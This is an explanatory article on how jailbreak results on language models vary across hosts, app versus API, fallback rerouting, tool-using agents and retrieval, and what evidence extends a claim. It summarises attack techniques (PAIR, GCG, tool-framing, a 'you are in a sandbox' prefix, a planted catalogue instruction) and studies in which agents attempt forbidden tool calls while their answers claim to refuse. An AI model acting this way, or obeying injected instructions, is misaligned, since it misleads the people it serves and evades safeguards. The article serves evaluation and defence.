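Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter the answers. One compressed weights, and the other used semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer for similar requests. Repeated attempts on a host with such a cache may not be independent.

The test detects a difference but doesn't show whether it affects jailbreaks. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured that effect directly for "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models without regional restrictions. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, and sent the same attacks to three of the services and to the official APIs.

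With one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google's API and 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers. With a different attack on GPT-5-mini, the score was higher through one reseller (0.04) than through the official API (0.02), though both are close to zero. A researcher who used a reseller could therefore publish a score for the named model that is too low or too high.

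Zhang and colleagues also compared endpoints' answers to test questions against the known "fingerprints" of many models. Eleven of 24 reseller endpoints matched a different model from the one they advertised. All three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints matched the right model, even though their harmfulness scores were so far off. A version of Gao and colleagues' test found a difference between these endpoints and Google's on two sets of harmful requests, but not on competition mathematics. Checking a host with ordinary prompts is therefore not enough to show that it will respond to a jailbreak the way the original does.

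The resellers' models may have complied as often as the official API but scored lower on harmfulness because their answers were worse. The score requires an answer to be valid as well as harmful, and the resellers' models were only about 37 per cent accurate on a medical exam, against 84 per cent for the official API.

### The API and the app

Encarnación and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of an app with an API. They put 401 multiple-choice questions about bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT and through the API, with and without web search, and ran each combination three times, all within a week. On the safety questions without search, answers differed 4.3 per cent of the time between two API runs, 8.2 per cent between two app runs, and 10.3 per cent between an API run and an app run, so the interface affected answers beyond the chance variation between runs. But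 only six of the 4,812 responses were refusals, far too few to compare the two interfaces' refusal rates.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a second model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations with ChatGPT, each 20 turns long. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed more in the app, but the difference was smaller. With 14 conversations per condition, these estimates are rough, but they are evidence against assuming that one interface is always safer.

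The same study compared its October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with results from an August benchmark. In August harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly the reverse. Someone comparing an API in one month with an app in another could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the interface.

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) tested seven models with psychological questionnaires and found lower hostility scores through the API than through the app. Hostility scores have little to do with refusing dangerous requests, but this is another result that differs from what people might expect, which is that an app for the general public would be more guarded than an API.

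Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, measured attack success on gpt-6-luna through two interfaces. Their attack adds text to a document so that the model picks a wrong answer from a list, for example by classifying a real password as a test value. It succeeded 88.2 per cent of the time through OpenAI's Decisions API, which returns only answers from the list, and 76.5 per cent of the time through an ordinary chat interface. The chat rate was 59.9 per cent when the model reasoned before answering.

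Birur and colleagues say that only the interface varied, but an interface combines several features. The Decisions API, for instance, doesn't allow the model to refuse and reports a probability for every option. The result shows that changing the interface can make a difference of 12 points or more, but not which feature is responsible. The attack also steers decisions rather than obtaining prohibited content. None of these studies sent the same jailbreaks through both a company's API and its app, so the size of the difference between those two remains unknown.

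### When another model answers

Rerouting makes it uncertain which model a jailbreak worked on. Suppose the company's app runs Quill 4 but hands blocked requests to Quill 3. Ana sends 100 requests. The classifier diverts 60 to Quill 3, which gives away 30 endings, and the other 40 reach Quill 4, which gives away two. In general, if b is the share of requests diverted, m the success rate on the requested model for the rest, and f the success rate on the fallback model, then

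observed success = (1 − b) · m + b · f.

In this example, the success rate in the app is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 32 per cent. Ana would report that her jailbreak works on Quill 4 about a third of the time, although 30 of every 32 successes came from Quill 3, which she had already jailbroken. Through an API without rerouting, the same requests would succeed 2 per cent of the time. The 32 per cent figure is still correct for the app, and the company still has a problem to fix, but it lies mostly in Quill 3 and in the decision to send blocked requests there.

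A dispute over Claude Fable 5 partly concerned this point. Shortly after the model's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only publicly available information. It also argued that bypassing a model's own refusals leaves the separate classifiers intact. In the three-layer formula, Pliny may have raised the middle factor without changing the other two. Anthropic is an interested party, though, and SecurityWeek doesn't report any independent check of the outputs.

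A tester can easily miss a switch between models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, recorded Fable 5's handoffs to Claude Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

One answer can come from two models. Anthropic explains that if a classifier interrupts a streaming answer, the fallback model continues from the text so far. By then, the opening message has already named the requested model. Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model starts again. A tester who wants to attribute a harmful passage to the right model therefore has to check the API's record of every attempt and find where the handoff occurred.

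Benchmark scores can depend heavily on how blocked requests are treated. Vals AI, a testing company, ran Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56 per cent when each block counted as a failure. Anyone testing a jailbreak on the same system must also choose how to treat blocked requests.

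BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks, blamed rerouting for a drop in Fable 5's scores after the model returned from a suspension with a new classifier. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that debugging fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and refactoring from 73.6 to 38.4, and notes that nobody has independently verified the figures. Rerouting alone would be a surprising explanation, because if Fable 5 still did as well on the debugging tasks it kept, Opus 4.8 must have averaged 25.9 or less on the debugging tasks rerouted to it. BridgeMind may have counted some blocked tasks as failures, or something else may have changed. The scores measure coding and are not direct evidence about resistance to jailbreaks.

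The fallback model can also change. Blocked biology requests to Fable 5 first went to Opus 4.8 and later to Opus 5, while Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 for requests about offensive hacking techniques. Replaying a biology jailbreak after that change could give a different result even if Fable 5 and its classifiers stayed the same.

The programmer Simon Willison reports that Fable 5 originally limited the quality of its help in one category, developing advanced language models, without notifying the user. After protests, Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Before that change, a tester who received a poor answer in this category couldn't have told whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard had limited the answer.

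## From chat to tools and agents

Suppose the library now lets its assistant look things up and send email for readers. The model's weights stay the same, but Ana's cast-list request can succeed or fail in new ways. What counts as success also changes, because the assistant can now give away an ending without writing it in the chat.

### From words to actions

In the plain chat, a judge reads the assistant's answer. If it names the murderer, the jailbreak has worked.

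The library then adds a read-only tool that opens the staff's plot notes, and Ana asks the assistant to consult them before it writes her cast list. It opens the notes, reads who the murderer is, and replies that it can't reveal endings. The safeguard worked if the library's rule only forbids revealing endings, but if the rule also forbids opening the notes for readers, the safeguard had already failed when the assistant opened them.

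With the email tool, Ana can ask the assistant to send the cast list to her reading group. The assistant might email the murderer's name to twelve people and then tell Ana that it doesn't give away endings. The judge therefore has to check whether an email was sent, who received it and what it contained. An unsent draft counts as a partial success at most.

Tools also change what the model reads. Ana's request may soon be followed by thousands of words of catalogue entries, some of which may contain other instructions. Ana can also split her request into steps that each look innocent, such as listing the characters, finding their last scenes and emailing the result.

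*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores actions in this way. Its 110 malicious tasks each require two to eight tools, and the tools are harmless imitations. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger and email an order. Fixed rules check whether it called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and a language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. A separate judge looks for refusals in all the agent's messages, because some agents refuse after they have used several tools. Each task also has a harmless version, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport, which shows whether the agent can do this kind of task when it has no reason to refuse.

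Leading models in 2024 carried out many of the malicious tasks without any jailbreak. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2 per cent on them. A simple jailbreak template written for chatbots also worked on agents after minor changes, and the jailbroken agents could still complete multi-step tasks.

### What models refuse in chat and do with tools

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of the same models as chatbots and as agents that control a web browser. Its test set, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful requests, which each model received in both roles. With no jailbreak, GPT-4o's rate of harmful behaviour was 12 per cent in chat and 74 per cent in the browser. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 changed much less, and as browser agents they attempted only 11 and 10 per cent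 of the tasks. GPT-4o was the judge, and a manual check found both false positives and false negatives. The tools weren't the only difference between the two roles, because the wording of the requests also changed. For example, a request to draft a message became a request to send one to a particular address.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, split the move from chat to tools into stages. They gave eight open models the same AgentHarm requests and changed only the accompanying instructions and tools. The table shows how often five of the models refused.

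| Model | Chat | Tools visible, instructed to answer in words | Tools visible, instructed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Without any tools available, a system prompt that encouraged tool use had little consistent effect. Refusals fell on all eight models once the tools were visible, and fell further when the instructions told the model to act.

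The first fall may be partly due to a change in scoring method. A language model scored the chat answers, but a program scored the conditions with tools by checking for calls to the tools that the task requires. The program might count an agent as complying even if the agent ran one harmless search and then stopped. The difference between the last two columns is more reliable because the same program scored both.

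Rodríguez and colleagues also ran a new GCG search on requests that a model had refused both in chat and with tools. Within 40 steps, the attack overcame every tool refusal they tested on Llama-3.1-70B and none of its chat refusals. On Gemma-4-12B, it overcame 20 per cent of the tool refusals and none of the chat refusals. A failed search in chat is therefore poor evidence that an equally long search would fail against the same model with tools.

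The effect is smaller when the tools can only inspect a picture. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models on harmful requests that came with a picture. The models could zoom in, label objects, read text in the picture and run code on it. All 11 refused less often with these tools than without them, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The share of requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 20.8 to 25.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.7, from 14.6 to 16.8 on GPT-5.4 and from 38.7 to 51.3 on GLM-5V-Turbo. GPT-5.2 judged the answers in both conditions, so a change of judge can't explain this result, and it agreed with human labels 97 per cent of the time.

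Averages like these don't show whether a model that refuses a particular request in chat will also refuse it as an agent. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) matched 384 harmful chat requests with versions for agents in finance, healthcare, education and law. Among the requests a model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call in the agent version ranged from 9.8 per cent for Command R 7B to 51.9 per cent for Qwen3-14B, across five open models. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to judge the chat answers and fixed rules to judge the tool calls. These rules wrongly flagged at most 3.4 per cent of harmless runs on any model.

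These percentages may overstate the effect of the tools. The agent versions named specific tools and the chat versions didn't, so the wording differed as well. Each comparison also uses only one chat answer, so some of the refusals may have occurred by chance.

A model can refuse a request in its answer and still attempt the forbidden action in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six commercial and open models jailbreak scenarios and tools that opened sensitive records. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79.3 per cent) where its final answer was a refusal. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the share was 7.2 per cent. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6 per cent of the harmful document searches occurred in the same turn as a refusal.

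In many of these runs, the model may have read sensitive data without revealing it to the user. In most of Cartagena and Teixeira's scenarios, any call to a tool that reads such data breaks the rules, whatever the model does with the data. They also don't count an answer as a refusal if it reveals the personal details planted in the records. The runs are therefore good evidence of forbidden access, but they don't show that the user received anything.

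### Which part of the agent makes the difference

An agent's longer context is one possible reason for the extra compliance. Kumar and colleagues tested length alone by putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens in front of each chat request. Harmful answers became more common on Gemini 1.5 but not on the other models.

Takehi and colleagues suspect that tool results draw attention away from the original request. They found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but an agent that decides to refuse has no reason to keep calling tools, so the refusals may explain the short runs. A second experiment is more convincing. Repeating the request and the picture just before the final answer reduced the failure rate by an average of 7.6 per cent. What the tools return seems to matter less. The failure rate was 34.0 per cent with a working zoom tool and 34.2 per cent with a fake one that returned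 the original picture.

The models still seem to detect harm when tools are present, since Rodríguez and colleagues could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the models' internal representations. But the signal of harm had to be stronger than without tools before the models refused, and the difference was largest for requests the models represented as only mildly harmful.

That may help explain why recasting a request as a series of routine operations reduces refusals. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* tested this with 1,040 matched pairs of prompts. The refusal rate fell from 80.7 to 69.9 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 85.2 to 45.0 per cent on GPT-OSS-20b.

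The software around the model also matters. An agent framework gives the model its instructions and tools and decides when to call it again. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models in five frameworks built for scientific work, using 50 harmful chemistry requests. The table gives attack success rates for three of the models.

| Framework | GPT-5.2, plain requests | GPT-5.2, PAIR | GPT-5.5, PAIR | GPT-6-Luna, PAIR |
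|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 56% | 2% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 36% | 60% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 76% | 60% | 26% |
| Biomni | 24% | 76% | 56% | 28% |
| STELLA | 2% | 62% | 54% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 58% | 38% | 8% |

On GPT-5.5, PAIR went from almost never working to succeeding on more than half the requests in four of the five frameworks. DrugAgent had by far the largest effect on plain requests to GPT-5.2 but the smallest on PAIR against GPT-5.5, so no framework is the most dangerous in every case. Because PAIR adapts its prompts to each target, the PAIR figures support claims about the technique rather than about any particular prompt.

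Small differences in the table mean little, because each request accounts for two percentage points and Lee and colleagues ran PAIR only once. GPT-5.5 filled all three judging roles, even when the answers were its own, and no chemist checked whether the answers were correct. Lee and colleagues don't know which part of each framework caused the changes.

One model can look safe in one agent test and unsafe in another. On browser tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.2 carried out 1.2 per cent of plain malicious requests and 20.3 per cent after red teaming. In Cartagena and Teixeira's scenarios with a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden tool call in 69 per cent of runs. The tasks, attacks and scoring differ, so neither result gives a general rate of unsafe behaviour for GPT-5.2 with tools.

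*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives relevant documents before it answers. It found that even safe documents could lead a safe model to produce unsafe answers.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan, 2026) tested five open models in four conditions to separate the possible causes of unsafe answers: without documents, with a document that contains the harmful answer, with related documents that don't contain it, and with random safe documents. Models that were safe without retrieval weren't always safe with it, and even harmless documents led some models to give unsafe answers. A document that contains the answer may simply give the model knowledge it lacked. Random safe documents can't do that, so if they make harmful answers more common, the model has probably become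 more willing to give them.

Developers also fine-tune models for tool use, which changes the build as well as the tools. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that models trained on agent tasks refused fewer harmful tasks and were more likely to carry them out. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B leaked information in 4.6 per cent of test runs before fine-tuning on harmless examples of tool use and in 15.5 per cent afterwards. That test measures misbehaviour that no user asked for, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Still, comparing a chat model with an agent built on a fine-tuned copy can't isolate the effect of the tools.

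### When a chat jailbreak fails with tools

Adding tools can also make a jailbreak less effective. Lee and colleagues tried an attack that puts a harmful request in the past tense, as if asking about history. CACTUS lowered the attack's success rate by 6 to 14 points on all four models. An and colleagues found that existing red-teaming methods worked less well on models with retrieval than on those without.

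Gupta and colleagues also tested agent requests with added pressure or jailbreak-style wording. Among requests the model had refused in chat, this wording raised the rate of unsafe calls on Qwen3-14B from 51.9 to 65.7 per cent. It made no difference on Llama-3.1-70B or Command R, and on Gemma 3 27B the rate fell from 13.2 to 10.7 per cent.

BrowserART's results were similarly uneven. Kumar and colleagues put a fixed text before each request telling the agent that it was in a sandbox, where it could do anything. Success rose from 74 to 94 per cent on GPT-4o but stayed at 11 per cent on Claude 3 Opus, where it reached 40 per cent when people rewrote the requests individually. Each attack ran only on requests that the agent had already refused, and earlier successes still counted, so the measured rate could not fall even if an attack made the agent less compliant.

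An agent may also be willing to help but unable to finish. Its chance of completing a harmful task is

P(task completed) = P(agent tries) × P(agent is able, given that it tries) × P(nothing blocks it, given both).

Suppose Ana's jailbreak succeeds 80 per cent of the time in chat, where writing the list is easy. With tools, the assistant attempts the job 90 per cent of the time, but the job takes six steps and the assistant has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. It completes all six in only 53 per cent of its attempts, so overall success falls to 48 per cent even though the assistant complies more often than in chat. A stronger model that complied equally often might get every step right and succeed 90 per cent of the time.

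AgentHarm includes harmless versions of its tasks, which help separate compliance from ability. If an agent also fails half of the harmless tasks, a low score on the harmful ones is weak evidence of a safeguard. Refusal rates alone can mislead in the other direction, because an agent that never refuses may still fail every task. The chemistry results mix both factors, since a successful answer requires some knowledge of chemistry as well as compliance. On a 50-question science test, GPT-5.2 scored 62 per cent alone and 70 per cent inside Biomni. The difference is only four questions, but greater ability could account for some of Biomni's higher success rate on harmful requests.

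An agent may also look safe because it rarely uses tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, compared with 21 to 33 per cent for the other five models. But it called no tools in 74 per cent of its runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement about which calls to make.

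That conclusion seems too harsh, because making no call is also the right response to a harmful request. Behaviour on harmless requests is a better guide to whether a model avoids tools in general. In Gupta and colleagues' study, Command R called a tool on only 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is therefore partly due to a general tendency not to call tools.

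The last factor in the formula covers missing permissions and software that blocks forbidden actions. Cartagena and Teixeira used a monitor that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. With a neutral system prompt, leaks of that data in the models' answers fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the test could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. Like a classifier, a monitor can therefore hide a weakness that remains in the model.

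### Instructions from a stranger

In all the jailbreaks so far, the person using the assistant wants the forbidden result. In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a publisher might hide a line in its catalogue entries telling any AI system to recommend its new thriller. When a reader asks where to find a cookbook, the assistant searches the catalogue and recommends the thriller. If Ana puts the line in a file herself and asks the assistant to read it, she is still attacking as the user, even though her instruction arrives through a tool.

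To resist a jailbreak, a model has to detect that its own user is asking for something forbidden. Resisting an injection requires it to detect that an instruction comes from someone with no authority to give it, even when the instruction is harmless. A model that refuses every dangerous request might still follow an injected instruction to recommend a thriller, because doing so breaks no safety policy. Similarly, ignoring all instructions in tool results might not stop a model from writing Ana's cast list.

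Success rates for the two kinds of attack can therefore rank models differently. On BrowserART's plain harmful requests, GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22 per cent. On *AgentDojo* (2024), a prompt-injection benchmark, attacks succeeded 28.6 per cent of the time on GPT-4 Turbo and 33.9 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tasks and agents differ, and the second gap is barely larger than would be expected by chance, but GPT-4 Turbo's much higher rate on harmful requests from users was not matched by a higher rate on injections.

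Injection success rates also need to be read alongside a measure of each model's ability. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested six models with 630 runs each. Attacks succeeded in 13 per cent of runs on GPT-5, which completed 89 per cent of its ordinary tasks. The rate on LLaMA 4 Maverick was almost as low, at 17 per cent, but that model completed only 22 per cent of its ordinary tasks and may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. In 639 of the 3,780 runs, the agent encountered the planted text and then used up its 35 steps without finishing its task.

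Reproducing an injection also requires different evidence from reproducing a jailbreak. Ana's request always reaches the assistant because she sends it herself. The publisher's hidden line works only if the search returns that entry, the tool passes the line on, and the model reads it before it finishes. If the library changes its search engine, the injection may stop working even though the model would still follow the line if it read it.

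## The evidence needed to extend a claim

Suppose Ana's cast-list request works on Quill 4 through the library's web page, with the catalogue search switched on. She could claim only that, or that it works on Quill 4 wherever it runs, on every Quill model, or on library assistants in general. Each claim covers more systems than the one before it and needs more tests.

### Four checks and four claims

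Each new configuration needs the same four checks. First, the tester replays Ana's stored text. Second, she adapts the technique to the new target, allowing herself as many queries as Ana used, including those on wordings that failed. If Ana tried 200 wordings on Quill 3 and the tester stops after ten on Quill 4, she may have failed because she tried too few. If the tester succeeds only after 2,000, the technique works on Quill 4 but may be much harder to use there.

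The third check is a control, in which the tester sends the plain request as many times as the jailbreak. The letter-code attack that Maple and colleagues tested shows why this control is needed. On all three models, the best variant left all 26 letters unchanged, so by their own definition it didn't encode the request. On Mistral-7B that variant succeeded 81 per cent of the time, while the best variant that changed any letters reached 28 per cent. Maple and colleagues give no success rate for the plain requests, so nobody can tell how much of the 81 per cent was due to the attack.

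Finally, the tester checks the log to see which model answered each attempt, and counts successes by a fallback model separately.

| The jailbreak works on | Tests needed | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| this configuration | The four checks in that configuration | Enough failures to rule out the claimed success rate, or a plain question that does as well |
| this build, wherever it runs | The four checks across interfaces and tool configurations | One configuration in which the build resists |
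| this model family | The four checks on a random sample of the family's builds | One resistant build if the claim is "all", several if it is "most" |
| this class of system | The four checks on a random sample of systems from several developers | Too many resistant systems for the claimed share |

"Resists" here means that replay and the adaptive attack, at a stated budget, both failed often enough to rule out a success rate the tester chose beforehand. Some jailbreaks may still work.

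A claim about a build can also be about either the products that use it or the weights themselves. If the phone app's classifier blocks Ana's request, that refutes "every product built on Quill 4 gives away endings" but not "Quill 4's weights give away endings when the request reaches them". Testing the second claim requires an interface without that classifier, or help from the company.

### When a result carries over

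Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when the result of an experiment in one population also holds in another, a property they call transportability. In their main example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by the ages of New Yorkers:

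P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z).

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that the researchers assign treatment x, z is age, and the asterisk marks New York.

The same calculation works for a jailbreak. Suppose Ana's request succeeds for 90 per cent of classics, whose plots the model learned in training, but only 20 per cent of new novels. In a library test with equal numbers of both, it succeeds 55 per cent of the time. A bookshop has the same set-up, but 80 per cent of its customers' questions are about new novels. The predicted rate there is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 34 per cent. An evaluator can calculate this rate without running the jailbreak in the bookshop, but needs to know how its customers' questions divide between classics and new novels.

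The prediction goes wrong if the tester measures the wrong difference. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language skill, which correlates with age but doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers reach a given skill level at a younger age, then people with equal skill in the two cities differ in age, and the effect measured at each skill level in one city doesn't hold in the other. A tester who sorted novels by price could make the same mistake. Cheap books might be mostly classics in the library and mostly new thrillers in the shop, so the library's success rate for cheap books would be wrong for the shop.

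A result therefore carries over when the tester knows which differences affect it and has measured them. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They want researchers to draw a diagram of what produces the outcome instead, and mark every part that may differ between the two populations. Leaving a part unmarked means assuming both populations share it. If every part is marked, nothing carries over and the researchers have to start again.

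The setup for Ana's jailbreak includes the build, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the classifiers, the tools and the mix of requests. If only the mix of requests differs, the 34 per cent is a sound prediction. If the bookshop also uses a different input classifier, the tester has to measure which requests it lets through. A different build is much harder, because nobody can yet describe the difference between two sets of weights in a way that predicts a particular prompt's success rate. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure helps predict which jailbreaks will transfer, but not their success rates.

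Outside testers often don't know which parts of two deployments differ. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes an identity record in which a system's weights, code and configuration each carry their own signature and version. If only the configuration signatures differed, a tester would know to look for differences there. She would still have to trust that each service runs what it has signed.

### Many runs on one build

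A thousand runs on one build measure that build precisely but don't reveal how much builds differ. Suppose a jailbreak's success rate averages 50 per cent across a family, with a standard deviation s of 20 percentage points between builds. If a tester picks B builds at random and makes n runs on each, the standard error of her estimate of the family average is

√( s²/B + w/(B·n) ),

where w is the average variance of a single run within a build, in this case 0.21. With 1,000 runs on one build, the standard error is 20 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of build. With ten runs on each of ten builds, it is 8 points, although the tester has made only a tenth as many runs. Adding runs on the same build shrinks only the second term.

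Research on the security of AI-written code shows how relying on one model family can mislead. An earlier study compared how often models write working code with how often that code is also secure. The gap narrowed over successive versions of GPT and Claude but not of Llama, the only family in the study with downloadable weights. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive releases from each of five other families with downloadable weights. It measured the gap at two numbers of attempts per task, and in all five families the gap narrowed significantly for at least one of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose weights are closed, had a gap as wide as the one reported for Llama. The researchers analysed 380,800 programs, but if all of them had come from Llama, they couldn't have shown that other open families behave differently.

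### How many configurations to sample

Suppose a tester draws three configurations at random from a long list and the jailbreak works on all of them. As with three successful tries of one request, the 95 per cent bound is 37 per cent, so the result is compatible with only 37 per cent of the list being affected. A stronger claim needs a longer unbroken run:

| Claimed share of affected configurations | Successes needed, with no failures |
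|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 of 5 |
| At least 80% | 14 of 14 |
| At least 90% | 29 of 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 of 59 |

If one configuration resists the jailbreak, it takes 45 successes in 46 tests to support the claim that at least 90 per cent of configurations are affected. Refuting the claim can take far fewer tests. If 90 per cent of configurations were affected, two or more out of three chosen at random would resist only 2.8 per cent of the time, so that result is enough to reject the claim.

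These figures assume a random sample, which testers rarely have. They usually pick models that are popular, cheap or easy to reach. They may also count the configuration on which they found the jailbreak, although they would have had nothing to report if it had failed there. They can't sample versions that companies have withdrawn or not yet released, even though people often want to know about the next release.

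If Quill 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 come from the same pretraining run, a jailbreak that works on one will probably work on the others, so success on all three may be little more evidence than success on one. A standard correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions in the cluster and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for complete agreement. If ρ is 0.9, ten versions count as about 1.1 independent ones.

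### Testing combinations

When only a few configurations matter, the tester can try all of them. Suppose the library can run Quill 3, Quill 3.5 or Quill 4. The library offers the assistant on its web page, in a phone app and through an API, and it can provide no tools, the catalogue search, or the search and email together. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 configurations. If the tester sends the cast-list request once for each of the same 20 novels in every configuration, that takes 540 runs, and the plain question takes another 540. The tester should run the configurations in random order, so that a silent update halfway through isn't mistaken for a difference between the web page and the app.

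She could save effort by starting from one configuration and changing one factor at a time, which takes only seven configurations and 140 runs. These invented results for the API show what she might miss:

| | No tools | Search and email |
|---|---|---|
| Quill 3 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Quill 4 | 1 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Starting from Quill 3 without tools, she would find that upgrading to Quill 4 cuts the successes from 12 to 1 and that adding tools raises them from 12 to 13. She would expect about two successes for Quill 4 with tools, so she would recommend the upgrade. The actual number is 14, because Quill 4 refuses the request in chat but not when it has tools. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Its size here is (14 − 1) − (13 − 12), or 12 novels out of 20.

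The letter-code attack has an interaction of this kind. With all letters unchanged, going from one example to two lowered its success rate on Mistral-7B from 81 to 80 per cent but raised it on Llama-3.1-8B from 1 to 17 per cent. Someone who chose the best setting on Mistral and replayed it on Llama would have seen almost no successes and missed the settings that worked better there.

Twenty runs per configuration are enough to detect only large interactions. A single rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 22 points, and an interaction calculated from four such rates has a margin of about 44. Averages are more precise because each version gets 180 runs. The difference between two versions, averaged over interfaces and tools, has a margin of about 10 points. Dividing the same 540 runs among the seven configurations of the one-at-a-time plan would give a margin of about 16 points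 for the difference between two versions.

The tester also has to decide how many successes are needed to call a configuration "affected". Suppose the judge marks 1 per cent of failed attempts as successes. If two successes out of 20 were enough, there would be a 37 per cent chance of flagging at least one of the 27 configurations even if the jailbreak worked on none of them. Requiring three successes cuts that chance to less than 3 per cent. But a configuration where the jailbreak works one time in twenty would then go unflagged 92 per cent of the time, so the tester shouldn't call unflagged configurations safe.

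### Affected versions in software

The CVE Program maintains an established public list of software vulnerabilities, with a record of the products and versions each one affects. Versions that a record doesn't list have the status "unknown", unless its author chooses another default. However, a record that names no platform applies to all relevant platforms. It would be a mistake to assume in the same way that a jailbreak report that names no interface applies to all interfaces. The CVE Program also recommends recording the configurations and deployment conditions that matter to an attack.

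A flaw in a component doesn't always affect the finished product. The *VEX one page summary* from NTIA, a US government agency, gives the example of a product that never loads the faulty code. Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a format for stating whether a flaw affects a product. Each statement gives a product one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets no default status. It allows one statement to cover several products only if the statement is correct for all of them, and it requires an explanation for "not affected".

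These rules would suit jailbreaks well. A company could mark Quill 4's weights as affected and its phone app as not affected. It could mark all Quill versions as affected only if it had evidence covering them all. If it marked a product as fixed, it would have to specify whether the fix covers Ana's text or her technique, because blocking the text doesn't necessarily block the technique.

A "not affected" statement for jailbreaks would also need a different standard. CISA accepts built-in protections as a justification only if attackers can't subvert them and they completely prevent exploitation by known methods. A classifier that blocks 99 per cent of attempts doesn't meet that standard, so the statement would have to give a success rate and a number of tries instead.

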